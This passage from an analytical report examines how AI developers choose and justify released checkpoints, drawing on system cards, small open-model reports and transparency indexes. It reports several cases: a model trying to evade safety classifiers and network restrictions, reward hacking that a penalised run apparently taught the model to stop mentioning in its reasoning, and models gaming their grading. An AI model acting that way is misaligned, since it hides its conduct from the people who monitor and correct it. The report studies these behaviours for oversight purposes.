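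The promise to block launches matters most for the choice between candidates, and it is harder to check. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have stopped the launch and does not describe what OpenAI's testers thought of the model. Pressure to increase usage also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A public example of OpenAI holding back a model with good A/B results because its testers objected would be strong evidence that it had kept the promise.

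### Paritok-4B

Coding agents resend long files and command output to an expensive model at every step. Paritok-4B is a small model that first shortens this material by deleting what the agent is unlikely to need and copying most of the rest. Shi and Chen (2026) describe in *Paritok-4B* how they trained it to imitate gpt-4.1-mini, a larger OpenAI model, and how they chose the checkpoint to release.

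The training run lasted 2,538 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 200. Shi and Chen did not choose by loss because loss measures agreement with one answer from the larger model (the "teacher"), not usefulness to a coding agent. They compared the last five checkpoints on 100 passages of code from projects outside the training data. The figures in the table are percentages, except for similarity, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the characters in the model's output match those in the teacher's.

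| Step | Agrees with teacher on whether to drop a passage | Share of teacher's drops it also drops | Share of its drops that teacher also drops | Text left (lower is better) | Similarity to teacher's output | Identifiers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 47 | 29 | 33 | 23.3 | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| 2,000 (released) | 49 | 24 | 33 | 23.6 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| 2,200 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 22.1 | 33.2 | 39.3 |
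| 2,400 | 49 | 24 | 33 | 23.1 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| 2,538 | 50 | 20 | 32 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 38.2 |

Step 2,200 beats step 2,000 on five of these six measures, but Shi and Chen released step 2,000. They say that the numbers they can publish do not fully determine the choice, and that a reader who repeats the comparison will pick step 2,200.

The differences are tiny compared with the sampling error. Step 2,000 agreed with the teacher on 49 of the 100 passages, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 59%. Step 2,200 agreed on 50, so its lead is a single passage. Even if the two checkpoints' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. (A model that never dropped anything would have agreed with the teacher on 59, so none of the five is good at this part of the job.)

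The largest gap is in the share of the teacher's drops that the model also makes, which is 32% for step 2,200 and 24% for step 2,000. The teacher dropped 41 passages, so the checkpoints matched 13 and 10 of them. These counts give little reason to prefer either checkpoint. Even in the best case for step 2,200, where it matched the same ten passages as step 2,000 and three more, three disagreements would all favor the same checkpoint a quarter of the time if the two were equally good.

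Shi and Chen chose step 2,000 because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. It is reasonable to rely on such tests, because the 100 passages were all extracts from files, but the model also has to shorten command output, error logs and other material. A checkpoint that does slightly worse on file extracts but handles real workloads is the better product.

But four pass-or-fail tests are a small sample. Suppose all five checkpoints took the tests and were equally good, each with a two-in-three chance of passing any one test. Each would then have about a 20% chance of passing all four, and there would be a 41% chance that exactly one of the five did. Without knowing what the tests were, or how step 2,200 failed, a reader cannot tell whether it had a serious fault or failed by chance.

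The other reason Shi and Chen give is weaker. Each passage is labeled by importance, and the final checkpoint, step 2,538, shortened the most important class more than the next one, the reverse of what they intended. This counts against that checkpoint but not against step 2,200, which had the better scores. The same reversal appears in the training data, where the teacher cut the most important passages to a median of 38% of their length and the next class to 41%. Shi and Chen found the two classes practically indistinguishable there, and they say the labels did not work as designed.

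They also disclose the runs they rejected. One gave extra weight to examples of dropping a passage, and every checkpoint from it dropped too much. They trained versions from a smaller and a larger base model with the same faulty weighting, so they describe their comparison of base models as a rationale and not a proper experiment. Their main consideration was that the larger model would not fit comfortably on the kind of graphics card they expected customers to use.

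### Agaram 2.5B

*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) explains the choice of checkpoint more fully than either of the other two accounts. Agaram 2.5B is a Tamil chat model that three people trained from scratch. They say that it and a smaller predecessor cost about $13,900 in total, excluding their own time and the machines they already owned.

The developers had already learned from an earlier version that a winning score can be misleading. They picked that version for a four-day public release in October 2026 partly because an AI judge had rated 57 of its 100 answers usable, the best result in its group. When the same judge graded the same answers three more times, it rated 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

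Before the pilot runs for the final model, they wrote down a rule, which combines minimum scores with a tie-break:

1. A checkpoint's translation score must be no more than 1 point below the preview version's, both into and out of Tamil.
2. It must make no mistakes on 15 questions about its own identity or on 10 messages from people in distress.
3. It must use software tools at least as well as the preview version.
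4. Among the checkpoints that qualify, find the best score on 100 chat prompts, and take the earliest checkpoint within 2 points of it.

The final run lasted 1,029 steps, and the team compared ten checkpoints from it. All ten met the requirements for translation and tools. The chat score is the number of usable answers out of 100, averaged over three passes by the judge.

| Step | Chat score | Requirements failed |
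|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | identity, distress |
| 300 | 38.7 | identity, distress |
| 400 | 40.7 | identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | identity |
| 700 (released) | 46.0 | one identity question |
| 800 | 42.0 | the same question |
| 900 | 45.3 | the same question |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | the same question |
| 1,029 | 42.7 | the same question |

No checkpoint qualified. The last five all failed the same question by accepting the user's false claim that the model had earlier said it was Gemma, a Google model. Kumaresan and colleagues waived this question and applied the rest of the rule, which selected step 700.

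The team granted the waiver after seeing the results, which a written rule is supposed to prevent. The waiver could not have favoured step 700 over the later checkpoints, because they all failed the same question. The team would still have chosen step 700 if it had waived the entire identity test, since steps 400 to 600 are more than 2 points below 46.0. It would have chosen step 200 only if it had waived the distress test as well. The standard was also higher than the one the team had applied before, as the preview version failed seven of the identity questions.

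The chat scores alone would not justify the choice, because all five late checkpoints are within 4 points of one another and the team treats differences of up to about 5 points on sets of 100 prompts as unresolved. When scores are this close, the tie-break takes the earliest checkpoint, so the choice does not depend on 46.0 being meaningfully better than 45.3.

The team then compared step 700 with the preview version and with a model from an earlier run that had gone through its data three times. They used 100 prompts that no model had seen. For each prompt, an AI judge compared step 700's answer with each opponent's twice, with the order reversed the second time. Step 700's lead was the percentage of judgments in its favour minus the percentage against. A second written rule required a lead of at least 10 points over both opponents, with confidence intervals above zero. Step 700 led the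 preview version by 30 points (95% interval 14.5 to 45.0) but led the other model by only 3 points (−12.5 to 18.5), so it failed the test.

Ramchand Kumaresan, the first author, released step 700 anyway. The translation results suggest why, since step 700 scored 56.9 from English into Tamil and the other model scored 47.6. The other model had also failed the team's translation requirement in an earlier round of testing.

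In an appendix, the team lists five departures from its written plans that affect how to read the results:

1. An experiment on repairing the preview version failed a test that was supposed to end that line of work. The team trained a revised version anyway, which also failed.
2. The plan called for 200 unseen prompts, but Kumaresan had time to write only 100. By the team's estimate, a lead of about 17 points was then necessary for the interval to exclude zero.
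3. The team had written no rule for choosing between the training mixtures in its first pilots, and Kumaresan picked one.
4. The team waived the question about Gemma.
5. Kumaresan released step 700 although it had failed the combined test, and the team later used the unseen prompts twice more, for information only.

The second departure shows why such a list is useful. With 100 prompts, the test could reliably detect only a large improvement, so the 3-point lead over the other model is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Someone who knew only about the +10 threshold would think the test could detect a moderate improvement.

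### What each explanation lets a reader check

| Part of the rationale | GPT-4o update | Paritok-4B | Agaram 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Launch or hold back; reporters later described several finalists | Last five checkpoints of the run | Ten checkpoints, plus two earlier models |
| Rule | Kinds of test, without weights | A comparison followed by real workloads, without weights | Written minimum scores and a tie-break |
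| Evidence | Descriptions without scores | Scores for all five, but no details of the deciding tests | Chat scores and failed requirements for all ten |
| Departures | Launched despite testers' doubts | Passed over the checkpoint with slightly better scores | Five, in a list |
| Who decided | "We" | "We" | The first author, for the release |

OpenAI's account is the most informative about how a large company weighs conflicting evidence, but readers can check very little of it. Without scores for HH and the other finalists, outsiders cannot judge how strong the case for launching looked at the time. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release, how the update had scored and what score it needed, but OpenAI answered none of these questions in its two explanations.

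Readers can check more of the Paritok-4B account, because Shi and Chen published the model, the test passages, the results for all five checkpoints and the scoring code. With these, readers can confirm that the published scores do not favour step 2,000. But Shi and Chen's list of released material does not include the four workload tests or the rejected checkpoints, so nobody else can repeat the comparison that decided which checkpoint to release.

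Readers can apply the rule to Agaram 2.5B's table of ten checkpoints and confirm that it selects step 700 after the waiver. They can also download the model and tell it that it once claimed to be Gemma. They cannot recompute the chat scores, because Kumaresan and colleagues withheld the prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts. They also have to take the team's word that it wrote the rule first.

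The circumstances of the three accounts make it hard to generalise from them. OpenAI explained itself after millions of people had seen the result, when staying silent would also have harmed the company. The other two teams volunteered their explanations, but they risked little by doing so. Neither had hundreds of millions of users, and admitting that a free Tamil chatbot gets confused about Gemma is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI, by contrast, was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT by November 2025.

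Reporters have compared OpenAI's account with what insiders remember. They found that the company had several finalists, though it had described only one candidate. They also found that it had measured whether users returned each day, which it had mentioned only vaguely, and that its testers' warning was more specific than it had said. No one has checked the other two accounts this way, so they may have similar gaps.

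## What do the system cards of the largest developers say about the choice?

In their recent release documents, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI explain why a model is safe enough to release and how it improves on the last one. None of the passages compared below explains why the developer chose the released checkpoint over others from the same run.

The passages come from documents published between September 2025 and November 2026. Some are about 200 pages long, so a reason for the choice could appear elsewhere in the same document. The comparison is not exhaustive and does not cover current documents from Meta or any Chinese developer.

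Release documents used to be much thinner. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google had published its safety document weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert had called the document "meager". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, with chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control.

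### Safe enough, better than before, better than its siblings

A developer can make three separate claims about the safety and overall quality of a released checkpoint, and system cards often don't distinguish between them.

- The model is safe enough to release: S(c) ≥ τ, where τ is the minimum.
- It improves on its predecessor p: Q(c) > Q(p).
- It was the best of the candidates: Q(c) ≥ Q(c′) for every other candidate c′.

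Suppose a developer requires a safety score of at least 90, and its previous model scored 80 for quality. A training run produces five checkpoints that score 92 to 95 for safety and 84 to 88 for quality. The developer could release any of the five and truthfully write that it is safe enough and better than its predecessor. To explain why it chose that checkpoint, the developer would have to say something about the other four.

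Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, makes the first two claims in detail. Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk as very low, arguing that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and that testing found no new worrying tendencies. The same argument would have covered any other Opus 5 checkpoint, unless it was much more capable or behaved much worse.

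The argument about weapons depends even less on the choice of checkpoint. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats Opus 5 as if it could, and relies on protections such as classifiers that check requests in real time and controls on who is exempt from them. It could have put the same protections around any other checkpoint from the run.

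The choice matters more for the weaknesses that Anthropic reports. Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. Both can happen if a model declines fewer questions. For example, an old model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 30, while a new one answers 68 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 20. Another checkpoint might have given fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. A rationale for choosing between the two would include a judgment about how many extra correct answers make up for one invented fact.

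*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which covers system cards from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, proposes a standard for them. A reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. The paper concludes that when a step is missing, the reader has "only partial traceability to the decision record". This is a good standard for a claim that a model is safe enough, but a developer could meet it in full without mentioning any other checkpoint, because every step concerns the released model.

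### Which checkpoint is the "final" one?

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that it takes "snapshots" at various points in training and that, unless otherwise specified, the results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place. Readers therefore know which model the scores belong to, which was unclear in Meta's Llama 4 ranking. But "final" could mean either the last checkpoint of the run, which would make this an implicit selection rule, or the checkpoint Anthropic chose after comparing several. In the second case, the card doesn't explain how Anthropic chose.

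Anthropic also says that it generally tests several earlier snapshots during training. It then decides whether the model has crossed its thresholds for catastrophic risk, based on the abilities of the "production release candidate" and the trend leading up to it.

To see why the trend is useful, suppose a dangerous-ability test has a threshold of 60%, and four successive snapshots score 42, 48, 54 and 58%. The last is below the threshold, but a little more training might take the model over it. If the four had scored 57, 59, 56 and 58%, the last score would be the same, but there would be less reason to expect a further rise. The earlier scores also make it easier to notice if the last one is a fluke.

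This is the closest thing to a selection rule in the passages compared here, but it governs a different decision. Once Anthropic has picked a release candidate, it uses the earlier snapshots as evidence about that candidate's risk.

xAI has become clearer about which checkpoint it tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September 2025, gives results for a "near-final release checkpoint". That wording suggests that xAI tested one checkpoint and released a slightly different one. The two may have behaved almost identically, but a few steps of fine-tuning can sometimes sharply reduce how often a model refuses harmful requests. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April 2026, the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless the card states otherwise. "Deployed" leaves less room for doubt than "final" alone, although neither word gives a reason for the choice.

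The Grok 4.20 card also reports a refusal score that is hard to interpret without knowing how xAI chose which checkpoint to release. xAI reused a private set of requests from its Grok 4 card, and a separate model judged whether Grok helped or refused. Reusing the requests makes the two generations easier to compare. If xAI also used them to choose between checkpoints of Grok 4.20, however, the chosen checkpoint's score would probably be too high, and some of the difference between generations might not be real.

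### Comparisons with other products

Developers usually compare a new model with one they have already released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol and describes a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.

This standard is demanding when a new model is compared with its predecessor, but it may not help the developer choose between candidates. Suppose the old model scored 90 on both measures, one new checkpoint scores 96 for safety and 91 for avoiding needless refusals, and another scores 92 and 95. Both checkpoints are Pareto improvements on the old model, but each beats the other on one measure. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

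Anthropic compares Opus 5 with other products in the same way. In internal monitoring, it caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, which Anthropic calls comparable to the rate for Claude Mythos 5. The comparison suggests that Opus 5 is no worse than a model already in use, but another Opus 5 checkpoint might have made such attempts more or less often.

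Launch announcements focus on what customers gain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promises output up to 30% faster than version 5.1, at a lower price.

Only some of these advantages could also be reasons to prefer one checkpoint to another. The number of tokens a model needs to finish a task can change during training, so a developer could choose the checkpoint that needs the fewest. But checkpoints from one run have the same architecture and number of parameters, so they produce tokens at about the same speed on the same equipment. Faster output may be a good reason to switch from version 5.1 to 5.2, but it probably did not decide which checkpoint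 became version 5.2.

Fable and Mythos are one model, though they can also look like two candidates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, calls them two "configurations". Fable, which is open to everyone, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Version 5.2 has the same arrangement, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's explanation of who gets which product is clear, but it covers the safeguards and not the choice of parameters.

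The 5.2 card focuses on changes since the last release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section titled "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning that Anthropic presents the risk as a change from its previous assessment. This saves Anthropic from repeating a long argument for every model and makes the last release the natural point of comparison.

A predecessor is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, as Olmo 3 Think is to Olmo 3.1 Think. That could also be true of the model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Under "Model dependencies", the card lists Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model it is based on, and it attributes the new version to algorithmic improvements in reasoning. Google could have continued training the older model or changed it in some other way. Even if it continued the same run, comparing 3.7 with 3.6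 would cover only the alternative of keeping the old model, not the unreleased checkpoints between them.

Google DeepMind also warns that it may update its model cards when it improves or revises a model. Its index page, *Model cards*, gives the date of each card's latest publication or update, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. A reader who wants to know which version a score describes therefore needs the card's date as well as the model's name.

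### The run in which Google penalised written reasoning

Google's documents on Gemini 4 Argon include a case that might look like a rejected candidate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

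The run had no part in producing Argon. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes it as "an existing small training run, not part of any production model". Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning, so the case explains a choice of training method, not of checkpoint.

It is still useful evidence about how to choose a checkpoint. Over the course of the run, Google measured the following changes.

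| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its written reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That 10% fall is much smaller than the fall in words about hacking, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

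In a similar run at Google, the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant after engineers excluded its reasoning from the penalty. This supports the idea that the penalty taught the model to stop writing about hacking. The evidence comes from a small run and one comparable run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

Suppose a developer chose the checkpoint from the penalised run whose reasoning mentioned hacking least. The last checkpoint would look much better than the first, with 61% fewer words about hacking in its reasoning. But its solutions would show 26% more signs of hacking. Judging by the solutions would favour the first checkpoint instead, so a reader needs to know which measure the developer used.

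Anthropic's similar error with Mythos Preview affected models that it did release. *Claude Mythos*, a summary of that model's 244-page release, reports that these included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reward code had access to the models' reasoning but may not have penalised its contents, so the effect may have been smaller than in Google's run. A full rationale for releasing these models would cover whether Anthropic had a checkpoint from before the error, how good it was, and how much retraining would have cost.

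### Partial explanations

Some documents partly address the choice by describing how tests and training influenced each other. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, has an appendix of less than a page entitled "Influences of Early Alignment Evaluations on Training". This is the question nostalgebraist raised about the same generation of models. It is narrower than the question of why a developer chose a checkpoint, since test results can change the training without deciding which checkpoint the developer keeps.

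OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to the card's change log, OpenAI updated the alignment section six days later to clarify which tests it had built after training the model, and how one test, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to the training. The update also expanded on the limits of the results, including that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

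Knowing that a test came after training is useful, because the training cannot have taught the model to pass it. But OpenAI could still have used the test to compare saved checkpoints, so a reader would also need to know whether the results affected which one it released.

The Astra card also has a section on "metagaming" during training, which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded. Dragan and Popa likewise report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. A developer that saw behaviour like this could sensibly reject the checkpoint. It could also change the training and continue, or accept a low rate because every candidate did it about equally often. A reader who knows only that the behaviour occurred cannot tell which of these the developer chose.

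General descriptions of training are short, even in very long cards. The introduction to the Opus 5 card covers post-training in one sentence, which describes it as a way to make the model an assistant that follows Anthropic's published values. In the Astra card, the section on data and training begins on page 6 and the next section begins on page 7, while the section on how well overseers can monitor the model takes up more than 25 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a section on data and training, followed by sections on the company's internal use of the models and on severe risks.

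### The five parts of a reason in each document

The table covers only the passage named under each document. "No" means the passage does not give that part of the reason for choosing a checkpoint.

| Document and passage | Alternatives | Rule | Evidence | Departures | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025: introduction to the tests | No | No | Results for a near-final checkpoint | No | No |
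| xAI, Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026: release process | An early snapshot, which outside testers used | No | Results for the deployed checkpoint | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026: introduction and risk process | Several snapshots, without a number | Only for judging risk | Results for the final snapshot | No | "We", for the risk verdict |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026: model information | Only the model it is based on | No | No | No | No |
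| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026: opening of the summary | Two configurations of one model | Only for who gets which | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 9 September 2026: change log | No | No | Clarifies which tests came after training | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026: penalised run | One small run, not a candidate | No | Changes during that run | No | No |
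| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026: opening of the announcement | Two configurations of one model | Only for who gets which | Improvements over earlier models | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026: opening of the announcement | Two products for different work | No | Better results with fewer tokens | No | No |

Most entries other than "no" concern other decisions, such as how to judge a risk or which customers should get which product. The Opus 5 passage comes closest to explaining the choice of checkpoint, because it states that Anthropic tested several snapshots and that the published results generally come from the final one. It does not specify whether "final" means the last checkpoint of the run or the winner of a comparison, so readers cannot tell whether there is a selection rule to look for.

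## Why is the reason usually left out?

None of the large developers discussed so far has explained why its release documents leave out the reason for choosing a checkpoint. Some have given reasons for withholding other things, such as training data, and those statements are the best evidence available. Other explanations are inferences from documents or conjecture.

### Nobody asks for it

Developers may leave the reason out because the templates for release documents have no place for it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every trained model, in nine sections that include intended use, test results and ethical considerations. Under this proposal, developers state which version the model is and how it differs from earlier ones, partly so that users can match known bugs to the right version. They also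 explain why they chose their test data and performance measures, but the proposal does not call for them to explain why they released this version instead of another one they had trained.

That omission was reasonable in 2018, when the format's worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how the format has since grown into a public case for releasing a model. The one for Claude 4 is 124 pages long.

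Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) presents this December 2025 edition as the current one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues score 13 companies on whether they adequately disclose each of 100 pieces of information, called indicators. The reason for choosing a version is not among them, though some indicators come close, as the scoring guidance reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows.

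| Indicator | What earns the point | What a company can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage including R&D | Total computing, with experiments | Which models the experiments produced |
| Risk thresholds | What would block or delay a release | How it chose among candidates that passed |
| Change log | What improved from version to version | How unreleased checkpoints compared |
| Oversight mechanism | Whether a body reviews core issues before launch | Who picked the checkpoint |

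IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trying out different training settings). Those searches presumably produced models that IBM did not release, but IBM could earn the points without describing them, and a company could score 100 without explaining why it chose the model it released.

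Developers disclose more when asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators when the researchers requested reports from them. The average score that year was 58 out of 100. If each new disclosure earned a point, the companies had already earned about 41 points from public information, and the requests led them to disclose information on a little over a quarter of the remaining indicators.

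Developers might not adequately answer a question about why they released one checkpoint and not another. Wan and colleagues also ask how much a model's training data overlaps with its tests, which likewise affects how far readers can trust a score, and none of the 13 companies gave an adequate answer. Neither the template nor the Index includes the question about checkpoints, and the claim that developers would answer it if asked is a fairly weak inference.

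### Trade secrets

Developers do cite trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information, although not about the choice between checkpoints. In its answers to the Index, Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that it withholds proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Twelve of these answers concern training data, such as its sources, size and languages. Eight concern computing and its environmental impact, and the other seven cover code, total cost, architecture, speed, the parameters themselves, future plans and numerical precision.

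Anthropic gives this reason even for withholding the amount of water used in training, so it would probably also give it for not explaining its choice of checkpoint. But such a broad reason explains little about what harm a particular disclosure would do.

Google told Wan and colleagues that exact computing figures, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could let competitors work out its methods. Parts of an explanation for choosing a checkpoint could also help competitors do this. Step numbers would show how long a run lasted, a series of scores would show how fast the model was still improving, and the proportions of a blend are part of the method.

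Other parts of the rationale would reveal much less. A developer could publish the scores of five unnamed checkpoints and the rule it used to choose between them, without disclosing step numbers or anything about its data. Trade secrecy is therefore a plausible reason to leave out some of the rationale, but a weak reason to leave out all of it.

Competition also affects companies very differently. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency on these topics depends heavily on each company's choices. Some companies have become more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

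### Reasons that nobody wrote down

A developer cannot publish a reason that it never recorded, and some choices rest partly on judgment. Zhou and colleagues picked LIMA's checkpoint by hand, and Ai2's staff asked their Olmo 3 candidates informal questions. Both teams published this, so a developer that relies on judgment can still explain its choice. It would be enough to write that three people read 50 answers from each candidate and preferred the one released.

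The reason may also be scattered across many small decisions. Suppose training has five stages, each with four runs of ten checkpoints, and the team picks one of the 40 checkpoints from each stage as the starting point for the next. Staff compare 200 checkpoints in all, but they could have taken any of 40<sup>5</sup>, or about 102 million, different paths, so nobody compared the released model with everything else the process could have produced. Fully explaining the choice would then take five separate reasons, possibly from five teams, some of which may have just kept the last checkpoint.

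For the large companies this is conjecture, because outsiders cannot see what staff wrote down. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is some evidence against it, because reporters found that staff had compared several final candidates, so at least the last choice was deliberate.

The most relevant statement from a developer is about who decides. In the Index, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff who build and deploy their models. Anthropic declined because its teams keep changing and because the information could endanger employees who do sensitive work. That is a fair reason not to name individuals, but a company can identify a decision-maker by role, as Anthropic already does for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews its assessments of dangerous abilities.

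### Lawsuits and gamed tests

Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model harms. This is an inference about released models, and applying it to rejected checkpoints is conjecture.

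The conjecture is still reasonable. In the invented example of four checkpoints, a developer that released C, which refuses 88% of dangerous requests, would have to disclose that A refuses 99%. Someone harmed by C could then argue that the developer had a safer version and chose not to release it.

Developers publish some faults of checkpoints they did not release. Anthropic told the Index that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered child-related requests in too much detail before the user's intent was clear, and that later snapshots did better. But this disclosure reflects well on Anthropic, because it found and fixed the fault. If a developer disclosed that a rejected checkpoint was safer than the released one, its choice would be much harder to defend.

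Another worry is that details of how a checkpoint was chosen would help people game the tests. Anthropic says it keeps some risk tests private because their contents could be dangerous and because published questions could end up in training data. These are good reasons to withhold the questions, but a developer can explain how it used a test without publishing them.

Anthropic also told the Index that publicising security incidents would show attackers its weak points. Explaining why a checkpoint was rejected could do the same. Checkpoints from the same training run have a lot in common, so the released one may have a milder form of the fault that ruled another out. Attackers who read a description of that fault would know what to try first.

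Future models might also learn from the explanation if it ends up in their training data. Højmark and colleagues changed the behaviour of o3 checkpoints with thousands of invented documents about a grader, but one published explanation among trillions of words would have a far weaker effect, if any. No developer discussed here has given this as a reason for not explaining its choice of checkpoint.

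### Is it enough to test the released model?

A developer could also argue that the reason does not matter. Customers never use the rejected checkpoints, so only the released model can help or harm them. If good tests show how that model behaves, it makes no difference whether the developer picked it by a careful rule or at random. None of the developers discussed here makes this argument outright, but it fits their system cards, which are almost entirely about the released model.

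The number of rejected candidates is indeed irrelevant if the candidates are independent and the developer releases the first one that passes. But the argument as a whole holds only if the developer did not also use the reported tests to choose the checkpoint. If it did, selection bias probably inflates the scores, and the released model was bound to pass.

The tests also have to be run on the model that the public gets. In its system card for o1, OpenAI warned that the production model might perform differently from the near-final version it had tested, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*.

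If the candidates share a recipe, how the developer chose among them can matter even after fresh tests. Return to the earlier example with a good and a bad recipe, and suppose the developer runs further tests on the released model. These tests are as accurate as the first, their errors are unrelated, and they played no part in the choice.

| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment, no earlier failures | Chance of misalignment, three earlier failures |
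|---|---|---|
| The test used for choosing | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| One fresh test as well | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Two fresh tests as well | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The model with the worse history is still more than three times as likely to be misaligned, but both chances become small. With enough good tests that weren't used to make the choice, the developer's argument is nearly right in practice. But it is hard to get tests whose mistakes are unrelated.

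A developer that relies on this argument could make it much stronger by stating which reported tests it did not use to choose between checkpoints. This would take one sentence and reveal nothing about the training data or the rejected checkpoints.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest way to find out more would be to add a question to the next Index about why each company released one checkpoint and not another. The replies would be informative even if most companies refused to answer. A court or regulator with access to internal records could learn more, because it could see whether a reason exists at all.

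| If the main cause is | A company would probably reply with | Its internal records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| That nobody asks | A reason | A written reason, and no decision to withhold it |
| Trade secrecy | A refusal, or scores without training details | A written reason, restricted to staff |
| Judgment | A description of what staff preferred | Impressions, but no score that settled the choice |
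| Many small decisions | A general account of its process | Scattered notes, or none |
| Fear of lawsuits | A refusal, or only flattering comparisons | Legal advice to leave the comparison out |
| Fear of gamed tests | A public refusal, but details for trusted testers | A security review of what to publish |
| A belief that only the released model matters | A statement that the choice is irrelevant | Separate tests for choosing and for reporting |

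Comparing developers does not easily show whether trade secrecy or legal risk does more to keep them quiet. The fullest explanations discussed here come from small open projects, which have few secrets to protect and are also unattractive targets for a lawsuit, so their openness is consistent with either reason. IBM would be a better case to study because it is a large company worth suing but has disclosed almost everything the Index covers. If IBM readily explained its choice of checkpoint, that would suggest that trade secrecy matters more than legal risk in keeping other large companies quiet.

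Retired models could also help to show whether a company is silent to protect trade secrets or to avoid lawsuits. The recipe for a two-year-old model is worth little to a competitor, but people can still sue over harm the model caused while it was in use. A company that explained its old choices but not its current ones would probably be protecting trade secrets. If it explained neither, fear of lawsuits would be a more likely reason, although the company might just never have written its reasons down.

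## What can an auditor not establish without the reason?

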